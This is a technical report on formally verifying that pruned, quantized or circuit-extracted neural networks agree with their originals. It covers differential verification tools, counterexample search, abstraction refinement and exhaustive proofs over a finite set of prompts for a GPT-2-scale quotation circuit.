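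Most of the pruned particle-jet classifiers disagreed with their originals somewhere in the regions tested. VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 queries. Seventeen of the 40 pruned copies were poor classifiers, with accuracy below 57%, compared with about 75% for the originals. The regions were also large, extending up to three standard deviations in each normalized input, whereas the circuit proofs for image classifiers covered only small areas around three images.

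### Why the output comparison matters

Differential reasoning did not help VeryDiff prove Top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to choose the same class on every input. On the two sets of digit classifiers, the tool proved 1,401 and 885 such claims with differential reasoning, and 1,433 and 895 without it. Maintaining the third zonotope takes time that the tool could otherwise spend splitting the region.

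Suppose the analysis shows that compression changes one class's lead over another by at most 1. Top-1 equivalence covers inputs where the original's lead is almost zero, and on those the copy's lead could fall to nearly −1, reversing the decision. Even a bound of 0.01 would allow such reversals.

The confidence condition excludes these inputs. At a threshold of 90%, the original network's top logit is at least about 2.2 above the next highest, so if compression changes this lead by at most 1, the compressed network still predicts the same class.

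Teuber and colleagues describe the failure on Top-1 equivalence as a fundamental limitation of differential verification. There is an exception when the original's top output exceeds every other output by at least 3 throughout a small region. A bound of 1 on the change in each output then proves Top-1 equivalence there. But an ordinary analysis of the copy will often show the same thing in such a region, so the exception may have little practical value.

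The confidence threshold also affects how much differential reasoning helps. At a threshold of 1 − 10⁻⁷, the original network's top logit leads the others by at least 16, and even crude bounds on the difference between the networks may be enough. Near 0.5, the condition is almost the same as Top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the benefit is greatest somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

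In tests on classifiers that identify varieties of rice, differential reasoning gave a median speed-up of more than 100-fold when the absolute weight differences between the two networks added up to less than 20, and the speed-up fell as that total grew. It was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, partly because approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer.

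### Quantized networks and newer tools

Teuber and colleagues left quantized networks out of their evaluation, although quantization should suit differential verification because it changes each weight only slightly. They explain that there is no principled argument that proofs from the available equivalence verifiers, including their own, remain valid under rounding. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) makes the same objection to solvers that assume ideal arithmetic. The objection is especially serious here because rounding causes the difference that the verifier must bound. A specialized tool, QEBVerif, analyses quantized networks directly and is sound and complete for them.

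*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses work from verifying the original. When a solver proves a property, it can record which combinations of unit phases ruled out a violation, and many of these records remain valid for the compressed copy. The records carried over better to quantized networks than to pruned ones, which suggests that quantization leaves most units in the same phase. According to the paper, the method's overall speed "may not be satisfactory", largely because it relies on a conventional linear-programming solver.

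*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead checks a weaker claim, that the two networks agree within the tolerance on at least a given share of the region. It bounds the difference between them throughout the region, then uses a probability inequality to calculate what share must be within the tolerance. Unlike a sampled test, the result doesn't depend on which inputs were run, but it allows disagreement of any size on the remaining inputs.

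The inequality can also be very loose. In their illustration, x is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Their method guarantees agreement to within 0.5 on 23.6% of inputs, compared with 13.9% for an older inequality. But the upper bound never exceeds 0.43, and the lower bound falls below −0.5 only when x is below about −0.56, so the bounds themselves guarantee agreement on 78% of inputs. This direct calculation is easy with one input variable but much harder with hundreds, and an inequality becomes useful then.

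Other researchers have applied VeryDiff to networks whose activation functions have been replaced with polynomials so the networks can run on encrypted data. Athavale and colleagues adapted VeryDiff's zonotopes to compare two runs of one network on slightly different inputs. Their tool, TwoSafe, handled a network with 500 ReLU units, whereas earlier work on the same property had handled at most 15.

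The evaluations of VeryDiff and SimCert cover aircraft controllers, image classifiers and other small classifiers, but not language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes to verify language models, but it addresses the standard verification problem for a single network rather than comparing two.

### Applying differential reasoning to circuits

Differential verification has to match each unit in one network with a unit in the other, but a circuit is missing whole units from the original model. Li and colleagues fill the gaps with dummy units that always output zero. VeryDiff already pads the thinner layer with zero rows, a technique from a 2024 tool called VeriPrune, although Li and colleagues present their approach as something earlier differential tools could not do.

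Zero padding corresponds to zero patching. Patching to an average a needs only a small change, because a ReLU unit with no incoming weights and a nonnegative bias a always outputs a. The difference at a missing unit is then ReLU(z) − a.

Padding makes the comparison possible but doesn't make the difference small. In the running example, the missing unit contributes up to 0.2 on the domain from 0 to 0.94. Differential reasoning removes the false difference between the shared units but cannot reduce this real one. In a deeper network, the difference also reaches later units that the circuit keeps, so these receive different inputs in the two networks. The proved digit circuits in Hadad and colleagues' main experiment kept about half of the neurons, compared with 95% in VeryDiff's pruned digit classifier.

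Patching robustness needs a further change because the outside activations come from a different image. The difference between the two runs then starts at the permitted pixel change instead of at zero. TwoSafe handles a similar problem by giving the two inputs one large shared error term and a small separate one each. For inputs between 0 and 1 that may differ by up to 0.1, it uses

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

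The shared term cancels when the tool subtracts one from the other, and the remaining difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A verifier for circuits would have to combine this subtraction with padding and copy the activations outside the circuit from one run into the other.

Differential reasoning is most promising early in a search like Hadad and colleagues', while the circuit is still almost identical to the original model. It also helps to prove numerical conditions like theirs, which limits the difference in one logit. The advantage should shrink as the search removes more components.

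## How counterexamples are found, checked and used

A verifier checks whether a component agrees with the original model on every input in a domain by searching for an input in that domain on which they disagree. Proving that none exists proves that they agree. Solvers suit this search because they either find values that satisfy a list of conditions or show that the conditions contradict each other.

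One counterexample in the domain refutes the claim, no matter how many other inputs satisfy it. Failing to find one proves the claim only if the search covered the whole domain. This applies to verifiers as well as sampled tests, because a verifier that reaches its time limit may have missed a counterexample in the part of the domain it didn't examine.

Counterexamples are also easier to check than proofs. A counterexample is an input, so anyone can run both networks on it and compare the outputs. They need exact arithmetic if the difference exceeds the tolerance by less than the computer's rounding error. A proof that no counterexample exists must cover every input. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) explains that the verifier Marabou records such a proof as a tree of cases that can grow exponentially with the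 number of neurons.

Teuber and colleagues proved in their NNEquiv paper that deciding whether two ReLU networks differ by at least a given amount somewhere in a domain is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are quick to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case.

### Spurious counterexamples

Verifiers save time by approximating, and an approximation can suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. In the running example, the circuit leaves out the term 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) and the tolerance is 0.2. On the full domain from 0 to 1, the missing unit's weighted sum ranges from −0.9 to 0.1. If the verifier encloses the unit between two straight lines, the resulting bounds on the unit's output are 0 and 0.1x.

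At x = 0.8, these bounds allow the unit to output 0.08, which would make the networks differ by 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. The verifier may therefore propose x = 0.8 as a counterexample. But running both networks gives f(0.8) = c(0.8) = 0.8, so the candidate is spurious.

Splitting the domain at 0.9 removes the spurious candidate, because the missing unit is inactive below that point and the two networks agree exactly there. In the upper part, the verifier can then return the real counterexample, x = 1. The fact that the first candidate was spurious was therefore not evidence that the networks agree.

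A cruder tool that bounds the two outputs separately needs more splits. On any piece of the domain below 0.9, each output's range is the piece itself, so the tool bounds their difference by the width of the piece. It has to halve the interval from 0 to 0.9 three times, into eight pieces of width 0.1125, before every bound falls below 0.2.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how branch and bound handles such candidates. Whenever the approximation fails to prove the property on a region, the procedure runs the original network on the candidate counterexample. It stops and reports the candidate only if it is real. Otherwise, it splits another ReLU unit into its two phases.

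### Merging neurons and undoing the merges

A verifier can also simplify the whole network before starting the verification. In 2000, Clarke and colleagues described *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, which replaces a large system with a simpler one and adds detail back only when a spurious counterexample shows it is needed. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) builds on a version for neural networks that merges neurons.

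Their method checks whether a network's single output can exceed a threshold t. An agreement check fits this form if the joint network subtracts one output from the other. Two queries then test whether f(x) − c(x) or c(x) − f(x) can exceed δ.

The method merges two neurons only if they push the output in the same direction. If both raise it, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two incoming weights from each source, and its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs. For example, let p and q be activations from the previous layer, neither of them negative, and let the output be

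2·ReLU(3p − 2q) + ReLU(p − q)

The merged version is 3·ReLU(3p − q). At p = q = 1, the original gives 2 and the merged version gives 6. The merged version never gives less than the original, because its incoming weights are at least as large as those of either neuron.

Writing N for the original network and N′ for the merged one, the procedure is:

1. Merge neurons to obtain a smaller network with N′(x) ≥ N(x) for every x in the domain.
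2. Verify N′. If its output never exceeds t, stop with a proof for N.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample x₀, for which N′(x₀) > t, and run the original on it. If N(x₀) > t as well, stop and report a real counterexample.
4. If N(x₀) ≤ t, the counterexample is spurious. Undo some of the merges and return to step 2 with the larger network.

In an example from the paper, the threshold is 14. The merged network outputs 16 on the input (0, 1), but the original outputs 9, so the procedure undoes a merge. The procedure must finish, because in the worst case it undoes every merge and verifies the original. With badly chosen merges, the series of queries can take longer than verifying the original directly.

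A proof carries over to the original because the relation between the two networks is one-sided. If N′(x) ≤ t throughout the domain, then

N(x) ≤ N′(x) ≤ t

A counterexample for N′ may not be a counterexample for the original model N. N′(x₀) can exceed t even when N(x₀) does not, so the procedure has to run N on x₀ to check.

Any upper limit on the merged network's output is also an upper limit on the original's, even when the two outputs differ widely. On the input (3, 1) in the same example, the original outputs −6 and the merged network outputs 6, so they would fail an agreement check at any tolerance below 12. After the procedure undoes one merge, the merged network outputs 1. The merged network cannot be used to prove a lower limit on the original's output, which would require N′(x) ≤ N(x).

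Verifying each larger network from scratch repeats earlier work, so Elboher and colleagues reuse some of it. If the verifier has shown that N′ has no counterexample in which a certain merged neuron is active, then after that neuron is split in two, no counterexample to the larger network can have both new neurons active. An input that activated both would also have activated the merged neuron and given N′ an output at least as high, so it would have been a counterexample to N′. Whenever the verifier assumes that one of the two neurons is active, it can therefore set the other to inactive without checking. Elboher and colleagues built this into Marabou and tested it on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark.

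### Proving that the smaller network covers the original

If the code that merges neurons has a bug, a property correctly proved for the smaller network may not hold for the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues therefore divide the proof into two parts that a separate program can check. Marabou produces the first part, which shows that the smaller network has no counterexample, and their new method produces the second, which shows that this result carries over to the original.

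The method uses a different kind of merging, from a verification toolbox called CORA. It removes neurons whose outputs have similar ranges and replaces their contribution to the next layer with a range of possible values. In the paper's example, two of the removed neurons always output 0, and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11 and has an outgoing weight of −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The smaller network adds this range where the original would add one number, so its output is a range that always contains the original's output. If nothing in that range violates the property, the original can't violate it either.

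The checker goes through the network layer by layer. It confirms that the remaining weights are unchanged and that each added range follows from the removed neurons' ranges and weights. It doesn't have to decide which neurons to merge, so it can be a much simpler program than CORA, and it can use exact arithmetic.

An error in the paper's example shows why such a check is useful. The encoding for Marabou mistakenly changes the added range to −0.05 to 0.45, which contains none of the correct values. A proof based on this range would not apply to the original network, and a checker that repeated the multiplication would reject it. The paper describes the method as work in progress and reports no implementation or measurements.

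### How quickly solvers find real counterexamples

Teuber and colleagues also measured how well NNEquiv finds counterexamples. For each of nine pairs of networks, they sampled random inputs, kept 100 on which the two networks gave different outputs, and built a region around each. They gave each tool two minutes per region.

NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 of the 900 regions, taking 2.7 seconds on average when it succeeded. The mixed-integer program found 305, or 315 when it skipped a slow preliminary calculation of each ReLU unit's range. Teuber and colleagues suspect that the mixed-integer solver spends most of its time finding a first valid solution, because it needs a consistent choice of phase for every unit before it can produce any input. NNEquiv determines the phases as it propagates each piece of the region through the networks.

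Every region was centred on a known disagreement, so running both networks at the centre would have solved all 900 cases almost immediately. The experiment compares the solvers, but it doesn't show how common counterexamples are or how hard they are to find in a region that nobody has sampled. A failed search is weak evidence that no counterexample exists, since even the better mixed-integer version found nothing in 585 regions, all of which contained one.

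It therefore makes sense to start with searches that take little compute, such as random sampling or ranking inputs by disagreement, and to use a verifier if they find nothing.

Because NNEquiv works with whole pieces of a region, it could in principle return a set of disagreeing inputs instead of one. In the running example, that set would be every input above 0.94. Teuber and colleagues suggest sampling from such sets to retrain a network after an equivalence proof fails.

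### Choosing how many bits to keep

Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, a preprint, use counterexamples to decide how many bits to keep for the weights in each layer of a quantized network. Their method alternates between two tasks:

- A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines its best candidates, looks for the fewest bits with which the quantized network still predicts the original's class on a stored list of inputs.
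- A verifier for C programs checks whether the predicted class also stays the same throughout small regions around selected inputs. If it finds a counterexample, the method adds it to the list and runs the genetic algorithm again.

The same approach would help in the running example. The one-unit circuit passes tests at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Once a verifier adds x = 1 to the tests, the circuit fails and the search must produce a different one.

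However, the experiments in *CEG4N* never used this feedback. The 12 runs that finished took one round each, because the verifier accepted the first proposal every time. These runs show that the two tools can work together on small networks, but not that counterexamples improve the result. The other two runs timed out. They allowed all 784 pixels of a digit image to vary, while the digit runs that finished allowed at most 10.

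The proofs also covered only a small part of the inputs. For a network that identifies species of iris, Matos and colleagues verified a region around one flower of each species. Quantization reduced the network's accuracy from 93.3% to 83.3%, so the original and quantized networks must disagree on at least 10% of the flowers used to measure accuracy. Those flowers show that the networks don't agree on all inputs, but they don't contradict what the verifier proved about the regions.

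### Rechecking a network after a change

Verifying a pruned or quantized copy from scratch repeats much of the work done on the original. Zhang and colleagues reuse that work in a tool called Olive. When branch and bound verifies the original, it produces a tree of cases. Each case fixes the phases of some ReLU units and has a bound that indicates how close the property is to failing.

An earlier tool, Ivan, starts verifying the copy from the final cases in this tree. Olive does the same, but first examines the cases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It starts with those that have the most units fixed, where the approximation is tighter and a candidate counterexample is more likely to be real. Among cases with the same number of units fixed, it takes the one with the worst bound first. Another version of Olive also spends some time on less promising cases, because the copy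 may behave differently from the original.

The order of the cases matters mainly when a counterexample exists, because the tool can stop as soon as it finds one. To prove the property, it has to cover every case, whatever the order. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,445 queries on 15 altered copies of five image classifiers and found that Olive was generally much faster than Ivan when there was a counterexample and about equally fast when there was none.

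Olive's average speed-up over ordinary branch and bound ranged from 1.7 to 36 times across the copies, and Ivan's ranged from 1.6 to 3.6 times. But Ivan solved more of the queries that ordinary branch and bound could not finish in 1,000 seconds. The paper's figures add up to 105 such queries for Ivan, and 78 and 85 for the two versions of Olive.

These queries test whether the copy keeps predicting the same class near an image, not whether it agrees with the original, but they can still help establish agreement. If a verifier proves that both networks predict the same single class throughout a region, they are Top-1 equivalent there. If it proves only that the original predicts a single class throughout the region, any input there that the copy classifies differently is a disagreement.

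Searches for circuits remove one component at a time and so produce long series of similar queries. Olive's approach might also speed up these searches, but Zhang and colleagues evaluated it only on pruned and quantized networks.

### Correcting an explanation

Counterexamples can also expose a wrong explanation of what a circuit does. Somani tests explanations in the form of short programs, using a surrogate because the circuit itself is hard to encode for a solver:

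1. Train a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to make the same choices as the circuit on a bounded set of simplified inputs.
2. Search for a program that explains those choices, built from parts such as counters, switches and tests for particular tokens.
3. Use a solver to look for an input in the bounded set on which the program and the surrogate make different choices.

Somani applied this to two circuits derived from earlier work on weight-sparse transformers, one that tracks quotation marks and one that counts brackets. Both programs agreed with every example used to fit or select them. For brackets, the solver showed that the program and the surrogate agree on the whole bounded set.

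For quotation marks, the solver returned the input [2, 0, 2], which stands for an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program output a double quotation mark, but the surrogate and the circuit both output a single one. The program was meant to explain the circuit, so this mismatch is an error in the program, even though its answer looks better because the only quotation mark in the input is double.

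Somani concludes that the counterexample rules out the family of templates the program came from, but not every possible program. A single input refutes only the programs that give the wrong answer on it, so ruling out the whole family also depends on the search having covered every program in it.

The refutation applies directly to the circuit, because the circuit also chose the single mark on that input. The bracket proof compares the program with the surrogate, so it applies to the circuit only if the surrogate matches the circuit on every input in the bounded set. It doesn't cover inputs outside that set. Similarly, a counterexample that Somani found outside the domain of the GPT-2-scale quotation circuit doesn't refute the claim about that domain.

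Somani suggests using counterexamples to improve the programs, for instance by adding a test or variable that the refuted program lacked. If the researcher only added an exception for each counterexample, the program would eventually match the circuit on the whole set, but it would be a list of answers rather than an explanation. After each change, the solver has to search the whole set again, because the new program may fail on inputs that the old one got right.

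### What an unknown result tells a tester

An unknown result alone is not evidence of either agreement or disagreement. In the NNEquiv experiment, there was a real disagreement in every case where the mixed-integer program timed out. In Hadad and colleagues' search for digit circuits, some of the cases that timed out were probably cases of agreement.

An unknown result doesn't mean the component nearly passed. When Somani reduced the permitted change in the small transformer's robustness test from 0.01 to 0.001, the proof method still could not decide half of the inputs. Another copy with the same intended design had passed at 0.01, so the outcome depended on the training run.

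The verifier may still have proved a useful bound before it stopped. In the running example on the domain from 0 to 1, the first approximation shows that the difference is at most 0.5x, and so at most 0.5. This proves agreement at a tolerance of 0.5 but doesn't settle the claim at 0.2.

The verifier may also have proved agreement on part of the domain. Suppose it splits the running example's domain at 0.9, proves agreement below that point and then runs out of time. The tester can claim agreement from 0 to 0.9 and focus further tests on the rest. Five random inputs from the whole domain have a 73% chance of missing every counterexample, because only the 6% of inputs above 0.94 are counterexamples. If all five come from between 0.9 and 1, where 60% of inputs are counterexamples, the chance falls to 1%.

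## Exhaustive proofs on finite sets of prompts

The proofs for image classifiers cover continuous regions, which contain too many inputs to run one at a time. A prompt to a language model is a sequence of tokens, so a domain can be a finite list of prompts, and every prompt on it can be checked. Somani does this in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, first for a model with about 8,000 parameters and then for one the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Somani drafted it with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Pro. He has published the protocols and a verification record for each input, so others can check the results.

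### Claims about every input in a bounded domain

Nobody can prove that a large language model will never produce harmful text, because "harmful" has no formal definition and there are far too many possible prompts. Somani argues for proving narrower claims that hold for every input in a stated domain, for example that a circuit chooses the right token on each prompt in a list. He compares this to work on a web browser, where engineers can't prove that the browser will never crash but can prove that particular routines never misuse memory.

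A sampled test can't establish a claim about every input, so Somani concludes that interpretability needs formal methods. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes an alternative. For example, one can estimate how often 0 appears among the digits of π by treating the digits as random, which gives one in ten, and revise the estimate if somebody finds a pattern. The Center hopes to reach reliable conclusions about networks by searching thoroughly for such patterns, whereas a proof has to allow for every possible one. A heuristic explanation could cover the prompts a model receives in use, which no list contains in full. But it could miss a rare exception, while a proof over a list of prompts would catch any exception on the list.

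Somani's goal for interpretability also differs from two better-known ones. Somani wants to let people locate the mechanism behind a fault, change it, and certify that the change preserved the desired behaviour on a bounded domain. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, favours research that people can test on stand-ins for safety problems in current models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work.

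### Symbolic Circuit Distillation

Somani's first project of this kind, *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), tried to automate turning small circuits from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* into readable Python programs. The domain was typically every sequence of 5 to 10 tokens over a small alphabet. This is the method described earlier that refuted the quotation program by using a solver to compare it with a surrogate.

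A proof about the surrogate applies to the circuit only where the two match, and to the original model only if the circuit also matches the model. The project's guarantee covers the circuit but not the original model.

The surrogate is less useful than it looks on a domain this small, because confirming that it matches the circuit on every sequence requires running the circuit on every sequence. With three tokens and a length of 10, that is 59,049 runs. After those runs, one can run the program on the same sequences and compare it with the circuit directly, without a surrogate or a solver. The surrogate would be more useful on a domain too large to list, but then its own agreement with the circuit could be checked only on a sample.

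### Why ordinary transformers are hard to encode

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani first encoded circuits directly. He trained a small transformer with a 32-token vocabulary until it chose correctly on all 128 sequences in the quotation task and all 128 in the bracket task. The circuit extracted for quotation marks had three connections, and the one for brackets had six. An SMT solver verified that both circuits had the four properties defined earlier: projected equivalence, invariance, edge necessity and robustness at the final internal layer.

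This worked partly because Somani had replaced the parts of a standard transformer that are hardest to express as conditions for a solver. One of these parts is LayerNorm, GPT-2's normalization step. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on the input and involves a square root.

His replacement, Signed L1 BandNorm, also subtracts the mean, then adds up the positive and negative entries separately. If either total is too large in absolute value, it shrinks every entry on that side by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total reaches the limit. If a total is too small, it enlarges the nonzero entries. Every step is piecewise linear.

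Suppose the limit is 2 and the positive entries are 3 and 0.9. Shrinking each by 1, stopping at 0, gives 2 and 0. If the second entry is 1.1, both have to shrink by 1.05, which gives 1.95 and 0.05. The change of 0.2 moves the calculation from one linear formula to another, although the output barely changes.

Somani's robustness proof cannot handle such a move. It checks whether the choice of token can flip only after showing that no permitted change crosses a boundary between formulas. If it can't rule out a crossing, it returns "unknown", which explains the undecided half of the inputs in the robustness test described earlier. Somani suspects that the boundary affects a whole type of input, because random numerical noise would be unlikely to affect exactly half of each task. He adds that another training run might behave differently. A method that treated the two sides of the boundary as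 separate cases, as branch and bound does, might have settled these inputs.

Attention causes a different problem. For the current position i, an attention head computes a vector qᵢ, and for each position j up to that point it computes vectors kⱼ and vⱼ. The products qᵢ·kⱼ are scores, which the head turns into weights aᵢⱼ. Its output is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

If a solver treats these internal values as unknowns, it has to multiply two unknowns together twice, once for the scores and once for the output. Solvers for linear arithmetic can handle 3x + y but not xy. A standard head also uses softmax to turn scores into weights, which adds exponentials. Somani instead uses *sparsemax*, which picks the list of probabilities closest to the scores. For scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0. Sparsemax is piecewise linear in the scores, so it removes the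 exponentials but not the products of unknowns.

Somani also trained GPT-2-scale models with these replacements. The standard model had a loss of 3.134 on web text. Sparsemax alone raised it by 0.063 and BandNorm alone by 0.184. Using both, together with a piecewise-linear activation function, raised it by 0.196, so most of the increase came from the normalization. BandNorm was still the best of the five designs he tried, three of which failed to train. In the May 2026 version of the preprint, he reported that solver proofs for circuits in a model this large remained intractable.

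### Installing a mechanism that is easy to prove

The July version takes another approach. Somani changes the large model until one mechanism in it is simple enough to check:

1. Remove the normalization steps by fine-tuning.
2. Replace selected attention heads with small programs.
3. Freeze the rest of the model and train only parameters that have no effect once the programs are switched off.
4. Extract a circuit from the result and check it on every prompt in the list.

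For the first step, he extended a method from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025). That workshop paper showed that fine-tuning can remove every LayerNorm step from GPT-2 models. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, the loss rose by only about 0.03.

This method replaces the standard deviation, which varies from input to input, with a fixed number. Dividing by a fixed number is linear, so the neighbouring weights can absorb it. Somani phased in the fixed numbers over the first 3,400 of 5,000 training steps. They ranged from about 0.03 in the early layers to 0.30 near the output, so a single value for the whole model would have fitted badly. The loss rose by 0.0087, about a twentieth of the increase that BandNorm caused.

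In the second step, a rule takes over the job of choosing where a head attends. Rules can refer to token identities, positions and fixed distances between positions, and can combine these conditions logically. For example, a rule could select every earlier position that holds a quotation mark. The head still has two trained matrices, W_V and W_O, which determine what it reads from those positions and what it passes on. If xⱼ is the vector at position j, the head's output is

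Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The prompt and the rule fix every weight aᵢⱼ, so the products of queries and keys disappear.

The third step matters because training can make an installed program irrelevant without anyone noticing. This happened in the small model when Somani trained only for correct answers. When he then trained with individual heads switched off, the mechanism could still move to a different head. He got circuits that passed all the checks by switching heads off both individually and together, while also training the circuit to work alone. Extracting the circuit again still sometimes exposed another path, and he had to continue training.

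At GPT-2 scale, Somani avoided this by training only W_V and W_O in the program heads. Call the model before he installed the programs M and the finished model M̃. When the program heads' outputs are zero, their matrices have no effect, and everything else in the two models is the same. Therefore

M̃(x) with the program heads zeroed = M(x) with the same heads zeroed, for every prompt x

This guarantee follows from the construction and needs no list of prompts. It is the broadest in the preprint because it holds for every input, up to rounding error. Without the programs, the rest of the finished model can do only what it could already do before the training.

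The change also raised perplexity, as mentioned earlier. That rise corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.036, roughly four times the increase from removing normalization.

### Checking the circuit on 1,280 prompts

The circuit from the finished model has three connections. The domain is the 1,280 prompts from the last of the three protocols that had failed to find exact circuits in the unmodified model.

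For each prompt, the verifier works out which positions the program selects and which linear piece of each activation function applies. This leaves only a linear calculation in exact fractions, with nothing for the solver to search. The one-time preparation took about 16 seconds and the prompts about 51 (0.04 seconds each), for a total of 66.61 seconds. To check this shortcut, Somani also encoded eight prompts in full, with every intermediate value as an unknown, and compared the results.

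All four properties held. For robustness, the formula given earlier gives a radius for each prompt, and any change to the entries of the last internal vector smaller than that radius leaves the choice the same. With only two candidates, the radius is proportional to the chosen mark's lead, so the prompt with the narrowest lead has the smallest radius, 0.01515.

A change of 0.015 is hard to judge without knowing the typical size of the entries. It would be substantial for entries around 0.1 and negligible for entries around 10.

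### Another route to the same answer

Somani then tested how much the model needs the two heads he had selected. When he removed both from the original model, before installing any programs, it still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98%). Some other part of the network can therefore do the task almost as well without them.

The proof of edge necessity doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns only the circuit, in which the other route is already switched off.

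The audit also applies to the finished model, because the two models are identical when the selected heads are zeroed. The finished model must therefore also answer 1,256 prompts correctly without its programs. With them, it answers all 1,280 correctly, so the programs change its answer on exactly 24 prompts. Freezing the other parameters prevented training from creating a new route around the programs, but it also preserved the existing route.

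The proof therefore shows that the three-edge circuit can do the task, but not that the model does it this way. In the unmodified model, the two heads might normally decide the answer, with the other route as a backup, or the other route might contribute most while the heads add little. To find out, researchers would have to identify that route and measure how much it and the heads each contribute when both are active.

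This is also a problem for Somani's own goal of changing a mechanism and controlling the result. Deleting the programs wouldn't stop the model from closing quotations, because 98% of the answers would stay right. Someone trying to remove a harmful behaviour this way would need to deal with both routes, and a proof about one wouldn't reveal the other. The audit found the second route just by running the model with two heads switched off.

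Somani expects adjusting the program heads may not be enough when a behaviour is spread over many parts of a model. The bracket circuit that included all 144 attention heads looks like such a case. He suggests fine-tuning that moves the behaviour into the program while keeping an explicit guarantee about what remains when the program is removed. He leaves this to future work.

### Objections to the result

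Somani acknowledges that the proof does not cover unmodified GPT-2, but argues that the work shows how to get from a circuit to a usable model with a mechanism simple enough to prove. That is a reasonable answer for an engineer who is free to use the modified model, but the proof covers only the circuit inside it. The verifier does not encode the frozen remainder of the network, so the full model's 1,280 correct answers were measured, not proved. An advantage of skipping the remainder is that the method might work on ordinary models that still use softmax, though Somani has yet to test this.

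A solver may not be needed for a list of 1,280 prompts, since running the circuit on each one would show which mark it chooses. Somani concedes this for the small model, where he treats equivalence on the 128 sequences as a sanity check. He argues that a solver is useful for other claims, such as those about continuous changes to an internal vector or the existence of an input with some property.

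In the GPT-2-scale result, though, these claims didn't need a search either. Testing the three connections takes at most 3 × 1,280 = 3,840 more runs, and the robustness radius comes from a formula. The objection is right that the solver was unnecessary, but the proof still holds because it covers every prompt in exact arithmetic. A solver would be essential if there were too many prompts to check one by one. For example, a template with ten gaps and 100 possible words for each gap describes 10²⁰ prompts, and checking them all at 0.04 seconds each would take more than 100 billion years.

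The counterexample that Somani found just outside the list is a more serious concern. It doesn't refute his claim, which doesn't cover held-out prompts for this model, but it shows that the proof establishes little about closing quotations in general. A table that stored the right answer to each of the 1,280 prompts would also satisfy projected equivalence and invariance.

A short rule is more likely than a table to work on new prompts, but measuring how often this one does would require a fresh sample. For richer syntax, Somani suggests rules with operations that scan the text, match pairs of symbols or keep a small stack of open brackets.

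Finally, the proof uses exact fractions, while computers round numbers when they run the model. When Somani folded the normalization constants into the weights, rounding in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, could make two algebraically equivalent versions of the model give visibly different values. He therefore folded the constants in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the versions in 32-bit arithmetic. He exported the exact fractions only after the two versions had met limits on numerical error, agreement on the top token, and loss.

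The certified radius offers some protection against rounding errors. If rounding changes each entry of the circuit's last internal vector by less than 0.01515, the choice stays the same, provided that the final step to the logits is accurate. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic should be well below that limit. In bfloat16, rounding a number between 4 and 8 can change it by up to 0.0156, slightly more than the radius, although almost every entry would have to move in the worst direction to change the answer. Anyone who deploys the model can also run their own software on all 1,280 prompts and compare its choices with the exact ones.

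## From verified components to claims about the whole model

Somani's exhaustive proof covers only a circuit with three connections. Even if researchers verified a replacement for every part of a model, the assembled replacements could still disagree with the original.

In a model with two blocks, the first passes its input on unchanged, and the second computes the function from the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9). The domain runs from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.2. A replacement for the first block returns x − 0.05, and the second block stays the same. Checked separately, both blocks pass, with differences of 0.05 and 0. But at x = 1, the original model outputs f(1) = 1.5 and the assembled one outputs f(0.95) = 1.2. The difference of 0.3 exceeds the tolerance because above 0.9 the second block multiplies any error in its input by six.

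The replacement also changes which inputs the second block receives. At x = 0, it passes on −0.05, which is outside the domain. If the second block were also replaced, checking its replacement on inputs from 0 to 1 would not cover this case.

### Four conditions for a valid explanation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, ICML 2025) proposes four conditions, called axioms, that an explanation of a network should meet. The explanation is a program with one step for each part of the network. *Abstraction* translates the network's activations, which are lists of numbers, into the symbols the program uses, and *concretization* translates symbols back into activations.

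| | The step receives the model's real activations, translated | The step receives the program's own earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the step's result with the model's activations at that point | component equivalence | prefix equivalence |
| Put the step's result back into the model and compare final answers | component replaceability | prefix replaceability |

Each condition must hold on at least a 1 − ε fraction of inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution. The component conditions test each step as if the earlier steps had made no errors, while the prefix conditions include any errors from those steps.

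Component equivalence limits how often prefix equivalence can fail, because the combined program can disagree with the model only on inputs where at least one step does. If each of twelve steps fails on 1% of inputs, the program fails on at most 12%. With 100 such steps, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues could derive a similar limit only by assuming that every part of the network is invertible and that concretization exactly undoes abstraction. Real networks rarely satisfy these assumptions.

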